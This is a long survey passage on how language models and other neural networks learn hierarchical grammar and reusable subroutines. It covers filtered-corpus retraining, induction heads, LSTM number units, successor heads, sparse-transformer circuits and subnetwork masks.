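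Ahuja and colleagues trained networks with other objectives for 300,000 steps and tried depths from 2 to 16 layers, but none matched the language models on English questions. Training time and depth therefore cannot fully explain the earlier failures. Neither can the training objective, because the language models that Murty and colleagues trained also did badly when training stopped early. Ahuja and colleagues also found that a recurrent language model learned the hierarchical rule for questions, which weakens the case that a network needs built-in tree structure, at least for that task.

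Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the language-modelling objective and the long training but varied the share of *centre-embedded* statements in the data. In these statements, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The standard training data includes them only in the copying task. When the researchers left them out, none of the 50 networks, each with a different random seed, learned the hierarchical rule. When the copying task contained only such statements, most networks learned it.

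Sentences for copying affect how a network forms questions, possibly because a language model has to predict their words. To predict "does" after "my walrus who doesn't sing", it has to remember that the subject is singular and that its verb is still to come. It makes this kind of prediction every time it reads a centre-embedded statement. A network trained only on its output can copy the statement word for word without working out which verb belongs to which noun. This would explain why both the objective and the data matter. The networks trained by McCoy and colleagues read centre-embedded statements but did not have to predict them. The unsuccessful networks in the later study were trained as language models, but on data without these statements.

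Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on simplicity. They wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear grammar for a simple agreement task, and compared them by the probability of each grammar *G* given the training data *D*:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G)

A grammar is more probable the better it predicts the data and the simpler it is. With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar was more probable than the linear one, and transformers learned the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With only 12 types, the most probable grammar let any kind of word follow any other, and the transformers showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules. This fits the idea that networks learn the simplest adequate grammar, but the comparison covers only two datasets.

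Qin and colleagues also found that variety mattered. They kept the number of centre-embedded statements fixed and changed the number of distinct syntax trees among them. With fewer than five trees, networks applied the hierarchical rule to sentence structures from training but not to new ones. In effect, they had learned a separate rule for each structure. With between about 5 and 20 trees, accuracy on the test questions fluctuated during training, while accuracy on familiar sentence types stayed perfect. With at least 50 trees, networks reliably learned the general rule.

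In a related experiment with mixed data, every run that settled ended at either 100 or 0 per cent on the test questions. An average such as 75 per cent may therefore combine networks that always follow the hierarchical rule with others that rarely do or have not settled. Ahuja and colleagues also report that some runs scored 100 per cent and others much less.

### Removing a construction and retraining

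The researchers in these studies could write training data that fitted both rules. With real text, researchers can instead delete a construction, train a new network on what remains and test it on the deleted construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this *filtered corpus training*. For example, researchers might remove every sentence whose subject includes a prepositional phrase. If the new network still judges such sentences correctly, it must have learned from *indirect evidence*, meaning sentences that lack the construction but are informative about it. In these experiments, filtering had little effect on judgements of grammaticality.

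Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used the method to study phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They worked with BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words intended to be closer to the amount of language a person encounters than large models' training data is. They removed all 2,448 examples of the construction they found, which appeared in about 0.02 per cent of the utterances. They then trained 12-layer transformers from scratch, three times for each version of the corpus.

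The test had 2,027 phrases that did not occur in the training text. The network had to score each phrase above all four of its faulty versions, one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and three with a word missing. The scores were adjusted for how common the words were. Networks trained on the full corpus got 70 per cent right, and those trained on text without the construction got 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Ranking the five versions at random would give 20 per cent, and 47 per cent is well above that too. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

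A further experiment tested whether networks would learn any word order equally well. Networks were trained on a version of the corpus in which scrambled phrases such as "ninety whopping a pages" replaced the real ones. They scored only 37 per cent on the scrambled construction, but about 43 per cent on the real one, which they had never seen. The rest of the corpus must therefore have contained evidence for the real construction.

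To find that evidence, Misra and Mahowald also removed other constructions from the training text. Phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural amount as a single unit. Networks trained without them gave the unseen phrases clearly lower scores, and removing a large amount of unrelated text had a smaller effect. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look much more like the unseen phrases, made almost no difference. This suggests that the networks had generalized more from the grammar of amounts than from similar wording.

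A surface regularity also helped the networks. In the BabyLM text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which makes "a beautiful five days" more likely than "a five beautiful days". When the researchers made adjectives and numbers equally frequent in that position, the networks' scores dropped substantially. The scores of a model that counts four-word sequences also dropped, though the other changes hardly affected them. So the 47 per cent probably reflects both grammatical generalization and word-order statistics.

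Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples of the construction into two halves, one with more varied words in its slots than the other. Networks trained with the more varied half usually gave higher scores to new phrases, but variety in the number slot made little difference.

With this approach, researchers can only test sources of evidence they have thought of. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, chose the sentences by calculation instead. They trained transformers with 67 million weights on Wikipedia text and used *influence functions*, which estimate how strongly each training sentence affects a network's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and retrained from the same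 starting weights.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and in all five networks. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random ones did, but some of the phenomenon's structural features were a median of 4.7 times as common in them. Like the BabyLM results, this suggests that generalization depends more on structure than on shared words. However, the largest losses were generally on phenomena that the original networks had not learned well, so some of the 12 points may reflect weak preferences more than the loss of a firm rule.

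Removing the evidence for one phenomenon reduced accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on others by only 0.3. Accuracy on other phenomena of the same broad kind fell by an average of 2.2 points. If related phenomena depended on one subroutine, one might expect larger drops in accuracy on the others. But the remaining sentences may have been enough to train a shared subroutine, so the small drops don't rule one out.

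Networks trained on filtered corpora do not always generalize this well. Dai and colleagues list several studies in which generalization was weak or failed for particular constructions. One is *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), which used invented words to control the evidence a network received about each word. Success with one rare noun phrase therefore does not mean that a network can generalize to every construction missing from its training data.

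### Words that only seem new

Testing a pretrained model is harder, because the researcher may control only its final round of training. *COGS*, for example, tests for a general rule by having models interpret "hedgehog" as an object. A pretrained model has probably read many sentences in which someone sees or feeds a hedgehog, so it may pass by using what it has already learned about that particular word as an object, rather than a general rule.

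A pretrained model's score on the original words may overstate how well it would handle a word it knew only from the test's training set. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky raised this problem in 2022, and the random-string experiment in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* confirmed their results.

Pretraining can help a model in at least two ways, by exposing it to the test words and by teaching it something more general. Orhan found a benefit even from pretraining on text without any English. Such text can have taught the models little about how English words behave, so some of what they learned must transfer between vocabularies. He also found that, among models trained from scratch on these small datasets, larger ones generalized worse, while the benefit of pretraining was clearer for larger models.

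Researchers who train a network from scratch can make sure that a test word is new by inventing it. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) uses 1,040 test items to separate memory of particular words from a general rule about categories, such as "things with the same name usually have the same shape". Some items use nouns from the training data. In 200 others, the noun is new, and the network has to choose between the shape assigned to it and another shape. Both answers are shapes, so a general preference for shape words doesn't help. The networks could retrieve trained examples but did not learn the general rule. The new nouns' untrained embeddings could explain part of that failure.

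## Reusable mechanisms inside small language models

A few of the mechanisms behind such behaviour are simple enough to trace. Researchers have found attention heads, and even single units, that perform one recognizable step, and have tested their contribution by ablating them. Most of these networks learned from ordinary text or code rather than from data designed to reward a particular procedure.

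### Induction heads

Suppose a transformer reads "plum desk seven plum" and has to predict the next token. A good guess is "desk", because it followed "plum" the last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the attention heads that make this prediction, which takes two steps in different layers.

At every position, a *previous-token head* adds information about the preceding token to the residual stream. In the sequence "plum desk ... plum", the vector at "desk" then also encodes that "plum" came just before. In a later layer, the *induction head* compares the second "plum" with this added information at each earlier position. The best match is at "desk", so the head attends there and raises the score of "desk" as the next token.

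When the current token is A, the strength of its match with a position that follows token B is W[A, B], an entry in a table with one row and one column for every token. The entries result from multiplying the tokens' embeddings by the weights of the two heads, which are the same for all tokens. The network doesn't store the table itself. For the rule to work for every token A, W[A, A] must be the largest entry in its row. In the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues analyzed, these diagonal entries have a positive sum, so tokens match themselves on average, though individual tokens may not.

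Olsson and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving each model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. Because the order is random, nothing the network memorized about English can help. But all the tokens appeared in training, so a head that passes could still fail on a new one.

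Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. To measure how much a model gained from context, they compared its errors on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error). It rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads appeared. Transformers with one layer developed no induction heads and gained little from context, as one would expect if the gain depends on a two-layer mechanism. The researchers then changed the attention so that a head could match a position partly by its preceding token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer transformers improved abruptly too.

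Some predictions got worse in the same period. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After induction heads formed, the model gave "Potter" a lower probability because it predicted "Dursley" again. A rule that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of a word would make this mistake.

Ablation gives the strongest evidence that induction heads help models use context. In small transformers without feed-forward layers, almost all the gain from context came from these heads. The result is less clear for small transformers with feed-forward layers, where the gain could also come from interactions between attention and feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so the evidence there is mainly that the heads and the gain appear together. Another mechanism that forms at the same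 time could cause part of the gain.

In the 13-billion-weight model, some induction heads did more than literal copying. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in the earlier versions that corresponded to the word the model had to predict next. Another helped sort lines such as "blue pear" into four categories, and placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. A head that serves several tasks looks like a subroutine, but these were selected examples from a model far larger than those that researchers have been able to reverse-engineer.

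*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, but the one with 3 billion stayed above it, so it had some other way to use the context. The paper also notes that words such as "the" have many possible successors within a single text, so copying what followed the last "the" is a poor strategy, and the heads need to adapt their attention to the context.

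Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, has a second kind of induction head. A head in an earlier layer finds the previous "plum" and copies its position, which the induction head then uses to attend to the next position. This mechanism also works regardless of which token is repeated, but it depends on how the network represents positions.

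Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training on a minimal copying task can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. The training data also affect whether a network learns to use its context at all.

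### Units that carry grammatical number

Recurrent networks have no attention heads, so they must connect a verb with a distant subject in another way. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined an English network with two layers of 650 units that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested whether the network still gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

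Two units stood out. Removing one mainly affected sentences with plural subjects, and removing the other mainly affected those with singular subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, or "little change" where the drop was less than 10 per cent.

| Example | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | little change | little change |
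| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |

No other single unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. The main findings also held in networks with different settings and random starting weights.

An LSTM unit updates its stored value *C* at each word according to this rule:

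C(new) = f × C(old) + i × U

Here *U* is the candidate new value, and the gates *f* and *i* are numbers between 0 and 1. If *f* is near 1 and *i* is near 0, the unit keeps its old value. When the network reads a plural subject, the plural unit's *i* rises and the unit stores the number. While the network reads "near the car", *f* stays high and *i* stays low, so "car" does not overwrite the stored value. Just before the verb, the unit raises the scores of plural verb forms.

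The gates depend on a signal that the verb is still to come. Lakretz and colleagues traced this signal to a third unit, whose activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply afterwards. This syntax unit has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units, which push *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0. It behaved the same way when adverbs, prepositional phrases or clauses separated the subject from the verb.

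The unit stores only whether a noun is singular or plural, so once that value is set, the storage step cannot depend on which noun it was. Storage is content-independent in this respect, although the sentences that Lakretz and colleagues generated always made sense and took their subjects from only 20 nouns.

Ten other units encode only the number of the most recent noun. They help with easy sentences such as "the boys greet" but give the wrong signal after "the boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues noticed that when the network predicted the wrong verb, the two long-range units were almost always right. They suggest that the short-range units may have outweighed the long-range ones. If so, some errors in agreement tests occur in networks that have a working mechanism for the task.

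Nested sentences expose a limit of the mechanism. In "the boys that the girl near the cars knows laugh", the network has to remember "boys" for "laugh" while it matches "knows" with "girl". The long-range units are already storing the number of "boys", and the short-range units track the number of "cars", so both would favour "know" over the correct "knows". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested such sentences and found that the network fails on some of them. The network has learned to store the number of any subject, but it seems able to store only one long-range subject's number at a time.

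### Successor heads

Some operations can't be entirely independent of content. A network has to memorize that Tuesday follows Monday, but it could still have one general step that moves one place along in any ordered series. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a step in language models, using eight series: numerals, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and letters. An attention head counts as a *successor head* if, for more than half of all the tokens across these series, it scores the next item above every other item in the same series.

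Gould and colleagues found these heads in three families of models, from 31 million to at least 12 billion weights. Not every large model has one, since GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, one head scored far higher than all the others. In each of 64 passages that required the next number or letter in a list, that head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

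The tokens' vectors help to explain how one head can handle several series. Each vector is roughly the sum of a part for the item's position and a part for the series it belongs to:

February ≈ position 2 + months

Gould and colleagues learned a way to separate a token's position in a series from the series itself, then combined the position of one token with the series of another. The combined vector decoded to the right token for every pair held out from the fitting. The method also mostly worked for Roman numerals, which they had not used in the fitting. For example, the position of "II" combined with the series of "January" gave "February". The exceptions were I, V and X, which are also letters, so V came out as 22, its position in the alphabet. However, the successor head did not always produce the next item when given these combined vectors, so it must also respond to something that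 this separation leaves out.

Within the position part, they found a feature for each final digit. The feature for 2, for example, occurs in "32", "172", "second" and "February". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Swaps to a larger digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Swaps to a smaller digit worked much less well, because the head favours later items in a series over earlier ones.

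The digit features did not work for steering days or letters. The head can still turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", so it must use other information there. It may combine one operation for numbers and number-like words with separate information about other series. When Gould and colleagues tested the heads directly on Roman numerals, those in all the Pythia models they tested did well, but the one in the original Llama-7B did not. The training data presumably contained many Roman numerals, so even the successes do not show that a head can step through a series that was absent from training.

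The same head in Pythia-1.4B also helps write acronyms. For example, when it attends to "Defense", it can help produce "OSD". Removing the head would harm both lists and acronyms, although the two tasks have no obvious step in common. An ablation that damages two tasks shows that they share a component, but not necessarily a subroutine.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In ordinary transformers, most components serve several functions, which makes circuits hard to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

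They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of *nodes* (individual neurons and channels) that could still perform the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (*dense*) transformers that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, a feed-forward layer computes two values at each position. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the string, where the second value determines which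 closing mark the network predicts.

The circuit does not use the words inside the string, so it should work whatever they are. But it is less general than an induction head, which can copy any of thousands of tokens. This circuit distinguishes only two kinds of quotation mark, and a third would need its own connections.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It computes roughly the proportion of opening brackets in the text so far, and closes two lists if the value is high enough. It therefore relies on a surface regularity, the density of brackets, whereas a general solution would count the brackets that are still open. Because Gao and colleagues had read how the circuit works, they could predict two ways to make it fail. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close two lists when only one was open. In a long nested list, the other tokens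 diluted the average and the model closed only one.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, an attention head copies its name to the position of its value. When the name appears again, a later head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type. This closely resembles the two steps of induction, and a modified induction head also appears in a network trained on addition. But the variable was always called `current` in the task Gao and colleagues analysed, so their analysis does not show that the lookup works for other names.

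It is unclear whether such circuits exist in dense transformers. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, which suggests that they too rely on an average. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different random initializations do.

Gao and colleagues then trained a sparse model to match the activations of a dense one, with learned maps to translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Because they had trained the sparse model to match, these results show that a readable model can be fitted to a dense one, but not that the two would learn the same circuit independently.

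Sparsity changes how a solution is spread over the weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The extra components in a dense circuit might carry out the same procedure in a more scattered form, or they might do something different.

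Even in a sparse model, a small circuit may not account for a whole prediction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for sets of 20 neurons that could reproduce a model's prediction on each of 16 prompts written like children's stories. For 14 prompts, the set gave the predicted word at least 95 per cent of its original probability. Removing the set cut that probability to a fifth or less for 11 prompts, but for some others much of it remained, so other pathways must have supported the same word. Finding one readable circuit therefore does not rule out a less general one that contributes to the same prediction.

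### From single steps to longer procedures

Each of these mechanisms takes only a few steps, and finding them in a network does not show that the network can combine them. In the failed *CTL++* network, every function worked on its own, but some could not use the results of others. A language model could likewise have both an induction head and a successor head without being able to pass the output of one to the other.

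Suppose a model reads "plum 3, desk 7, plum" and must add one to the number paired with "plum". A compositional solution would first retrieve the 3 and then increase it to 4. A researcher could test for this with activation patching by replacing the retrieved 3 with a 5, which should change the answer to 6.

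## Searching for a separate subnetwork for each subroutine

Researchers found induction heads, number units and successor heads by examining components one at a time. That works when a single component performs most of a step, but a subroutine could also be spread over thousands of weights in several layers. To look for a subroutine like that, researchers can specify it in advance and use an optimization procedure to choose which weights to keep. The result is a *subnetwork mask*, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps some parts of a trained network and removes the rest.

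### Training a mask

The researcher first trains a network on a whole task and then freezes its weights. Next, the researcher multiplies each weight by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The researcher then trains just the gates on a smaller task that needs only the subroutine in question.

This training has two aims, to do the smaller task well and to keep as few weights as possible. If *w* stands for the weights and *g* for the gates, the procedure is:

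minimize L(w₁g₁, w₂g₂, …) + λ(g₁ + g₂ + …)

Here L is the network's error on the smaller task, and λ sets the penalty for size. Without the penalty, training could leave every gate open and fail to isolate a subnetwork.

Gates that end up between 0 and 1 would be a problem. A network that uses 0.3 of one weight and 0.8 of another has in effect learned new weights, and may compute something the original network did not. The gates therefore have to finish at 0 or 1, but gradual training cannot jump between two values. *Continuous sparsification*, a method introduced by Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, gets around this by computing each gate from another number, *s*:

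g = σ(βs), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts *s* in small steps while β rises on a fixed schedule. When β is 1, an *s* of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.51 and an *s* of −0.05 gives 0.49, so the two weights count almost equally. When β reaches 200, the same values give 0.99995 and 0.00005. When training ends, the mask keeps every weight whose *s* is positive.

Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and gates together because they wanted smaller networks that still performed well. To find out what a network has already learned, researchers freeze the weights and train only the gates.

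A finished mask allows two tests. The first runs the subnetwork alone to see whether it can perform the smaller task. The second inverts the mask, which ablates the subnetwork and keeps everything else.

### Addition, multiplication and SCAN

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used an earlier kind of mask, in which each weight has a learned probability of being kept and masks are sampled at random during training. They looked for two properties that a network should have: using different weights for different functions, and using the same weights wherever it needs the same function.

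In one experiment, a network received two numbers below 100 and a symbol that told it whether to add or multiply them, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which encourages the network to share weights between them. In another experiment, the network received four numbers and had to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Both sums used the same operation, but each had its own inputs and outputs.

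The researchers trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM on each task. Every subnetwork performed its own subroutine perfectly and almost nothing else. With only its addition weights, for example, the feed-forward network got every addition right and every multiplication wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the researchers removed a subnetwork.

| Network | Subnetwork removed | Same operation or sum | The other one |
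|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | addition | 13 | 69 |
| Feed-forward | multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | addition | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2 | 1 |
| Feed-forward | *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM | *a* + *b* | 2 | 100 |

The subnetworks for addition and multiplication were only partly separate, since removing one also impaired the other operation. They shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle layers. The subnetworks for the two sums were almost completely separate, so the networks had learned addition twice, although a single adder could have computed both sums.

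Csordás and colleagues tested whether the method can detect shared weights. They edited a trained feed-forward network by hand, copying the input and output weights of one sum to the other so that the middle layers processed both sums in the same way. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

The researchers suggest that networks fail to reuse functions because they have difficulty learning to route information. To share one adder, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different places. But the weights that carry information also transform it. The failed *CTL++* network had a similar problem, since its two groups of functions represented the same symbol differently.

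A network trained on images also reused few of its weights. It learned to recognize handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. The tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights as long as the network had enough unused ones, even though a new first layer could have undone each shuffle and let every task use the same later layers.

For SCAN, the researchers first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all commands, including ones like "jump twice". They then froze these networks and trained masks on Lake and Baroni's harder training set, in which "jump" appears only by itself. If a network has one procedure for "twice" that works with any verb, training the mask on commands such as "walk twice" should keep that procedure, and training it on "jump" alone should keep the link between "jump" and JUMP. The subnetwork should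 then handle "jump twice" correctly.

The subnetworks did much worse on the composed "jump" commands. The LSTM's mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned separate patterns for when to write JUMP, rather than rules that apply to any verb. A lack of evidence about "jump" might fully explain the failure in Lake and Baroni's experiment, but it can't fully explain this one, because the full networks had already learned the composed commands.

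The conclusion may still be too strong. In any such network, each action has its own output weights, and the mask only had to keep those needed to output a single JUMP. The LSTM's state varies more during longer outputs, so it may need more of these weights to produce them, even if every earlier step is general. Removing them could make a general procedure fail at its last step. The subnetworks also did considerably better on the withheld commands than networks trained only on the harder training set, so some of what they had learned carried over.

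A similar experiment on school mathematics tasks, such as sorting numbers and solving equations, had a similar result. Masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard problems that follow the same rules.

### Detecting singular and plural

Lepori and colleagues searched for subnetworks that carry out specific steps. They point out that the SCAN experiment did not look for a subnetwork for any particular operation, such as "twice". Their language experiments used BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer that reads a sentence in both directions. The model received four sentences at a time, three of which followed a rule, and had to choose the one that did not. It turned each sentence into a vector and chose the sentence whose vector was least similar to the others. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

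One rule was that the subject and the verb must both be singular, as in "the farmer near the parent is old". The odd sentence broke this rule by having a plural in one of the two places, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young". A second rule required both to be plural. Two more rules applied to reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" and "themselves", and the nouns they refer to. The researchers trained three networks from scratch for each rule, and all scored at least 99.7 per cent.

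The singular rule has two parts, one that checks the subject and one that checks the verb. To find a subnetwork for the subject check, the researchers trained a mask on sets of four sentences, three with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, whatever the form of the verb. They then tested it on two other kinds of set, each with three correct sentences and one odd one. The odd sentence had a plural subject in the "subject sets" and a plural verb in the "verb sets".

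They call a network *structurally compositional* if it breaks its task into subroutines and has a separate subnetwork for each. This leads to a pair of predictions. The subject subnetwork should do better on subject sets than on verb sets, and the rest of the network should do the opposite. Subtracting the accuracy on verb sets from the accuracy on subject sets gives a single score for each. With invented accuracies, the result might look like this:

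| | Subject sets | Verb sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject subnetwork alone | 95 | 30 | +65 |
| Rest of the network | 40 | 90 | −50 |

A network that stored only templates for whole correct sentences would have no part that checks the subject but not the verb, so both differences should be close to zero.

The second test measures what the rest of the network can do without the subnetwork, which the first test cannot show. Suppose the subnetwork scores +65, but the rest of the network gets 25 per cent on both kinds of set. Then the subnetwork can check subjects, but it must include weights that the network also needs for verbs. If the rest of the network instead gets 90 per cent on both, it can check subjects without the subnetwork, perhaps because it has a second copy of the same step.

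In the networks trained from scratch, all four kinds of subnetwork (for subjects, verbs, pronouns and antecedents) did significantly better on the sets they were meant for. Ablation had the predicted effect for subjects, pronouns and antecedents, but for verbs the difference after ablation was not significant. So the evidence for a separate subject check is good, but the networks may not have had an equally separate check for verbs.

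The subnetworks also varied in size. For the singular subject check, the smallest had about 324,000 of the 12.8 million weights that the masks could remove, and the largest had 2.7 million. Networks that differed only in their random seed seem to use very different numbers of weights for the same step, though the masks also came from different training settings.

The researchers repeated the experiment with pretrained BERT-Small networks. After ablation, these showed the predicted difference more reliably than the networks trained from scratch. One possible reason is that grammatical number matters in many sentences, so a network pretrained on a lot of text already has a reusable way to detect it. In a network trained only on sets of four sentences, the subject check has no other use. However, two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular pronoun rule, scoring about 65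 per cent. In parallel experiments with images, pretraining brought no clear benefit.

### Is the subject check content-independent?

A separate subnetwork for checking the subject could still consist of a separate rule for each noun and pass the tests above.

Lepori and colleagues say that the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so a network can check it without analyzing the sentence. They do not see this as a problem, because they were asking how a network organizes its subroutines, not how each one works.

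The vocabulary may make the check even easier. In the paper's example sentences, the subjects are words such as "farmer", "pilot" and "novel", while the other nouns are words such as "parent", "chef" and "dancer". No noun appears in both roles. If this is true of the whole dataset, a network could ignore word order and respond to any plural noun from the first group.

To test whether a subnetwork identifies subjects in general or relies on a list of nouns, one could train a mask on the original sentences and then swap the subject nouns with the nouns after the preposition, as in "the chefs near the pilot is old". A subnetwork that identifies subjects in general should still detect the plural subject, whereas one that relies on a list would miss it. The test would be fair only if the network had learned from other training that "chefs" is plural.

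The subroutines also combine in a very simple way. Every correct sentence in the singular task has a singular subject and a singular verb, so the network only has to treat a sentence as odd if either word is plural, without comparing the two. The experiment is good evidence that a small network can learn separate checks, but it doesn't show that one check can pass its result to another or be reused in a different task.

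### Circuits for ten string operations

Reuse is easier to study in a network that has learned several related operations. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million weights on PCFG SET. It has an encoder, which reads the command, and a decoder, which writes the output. They then looked for a circuit for each of the ten operations. Four of these take two strings, and the other six take one. Applied to A B C D, the six give:

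| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

They also used continuous sparsification, but attached the gates to activations, the values that the network computes while it runs, instead of to weights. A closed gate replaces an activation with its average over examples of the operation in question. With *z* for the activation and *z̄* for the average, the network uses:

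g × z + (1 − g) × z̄

They also changed each circuit's training goal from giving correct answers to matching the full network's probabilities. They measured success by *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the circuit and the full network give identical probabilities and 0 if their probabilities do not overlap. Each circuit for the six operations above scored more than 0.94 on its own operation.

A circuit for one operation can look faithful on another because the two operations produce similar outputs. The copy circuit's faithfulness on swap commands averaged 0.64 over all output tokens. But swapping the ends of A B C D E gives E B C D A, so a circuit that only copied would still get three of the five letters right. On the tokens where copy and swap should give different outputs, faithfulness fell to 0.01, so the copy circuit did almost none of the swapping.

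The repeat circuit was less specialised, and also got 90 per cent of copy commands right. A circuit that could only repeat would have written each string twice, so this one must have kept some of the parts that respond to the command word. The echo and swap circuits could also copy, but the copy circuit could not do the other operations.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that echo, repeat and swap may use the copy operation. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and the larger circuits contained most of it. In the decoder, it kept mostly the attention modules that bring in information from the encoder. If larger operations use these same parts to transfer letters, copying is a good candidate for a shared subroutine. But any operation that writes letters from the input has to transfer them, so the shared parts might handle transfer in general rather than copy a string in order. Activation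 patching could help distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the shared parts carry the same information during a copy and a swap.

To compare circuits, the researchers divided the number of activations that two circuits share by the number in at least one of them. This overlap was between 0.20 and 0.30 for most pairs, but between 0.36 and 0.42 for reverse, swap and shift.

Some overlap would occur by chance. In one set of runs, the copy circuit kept about 13 per cent of the activations and the repeat circuit about 20 per cent. Two random selections of these sizes would overlap by about 0.09 on average. The observed values are well above that, but this baseline is too low because it assumes that the circuits are spread evenly over the network. If most circuits are concentrated in the same modules, they will overlap more, even if they do unrelated things there.

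Overlap between circuits also poorly predicts what they can do. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared the most activations, but they were generally worse at other operations than the circuits for echo and repeat. Two circuits can use many of the same parts in different ways, or differ in a few parts that determine the result.

### Combining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every activation that belongs to at least one of the two. The most striking result was on echo commands, where the repeat circuit alone got 6 per cent right and the reverse circuit none, but their union got 78 per cent.

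Echo is not a combination of the other two operations, even though this result looks like composition. Repeating A B C and then reversing the result gives C B A C B A, as does reversing first and then repeating, but echo should give A B C C. If the circuits were subroutines that passed results to each other, joining them would probably not produce an echo.

The operations might still share smaller steps. To repeat a string, the network has to continue after the last letter, and to reverse one, it has to start by finding the last letter. Echo adds a second copy of the last letter to the end of the string, so it needs both steps. If the union combines them, the network is still composing subroutines, but nobody has shown that it does. To test this, researchers would have to locate the two steps and change each one separately.

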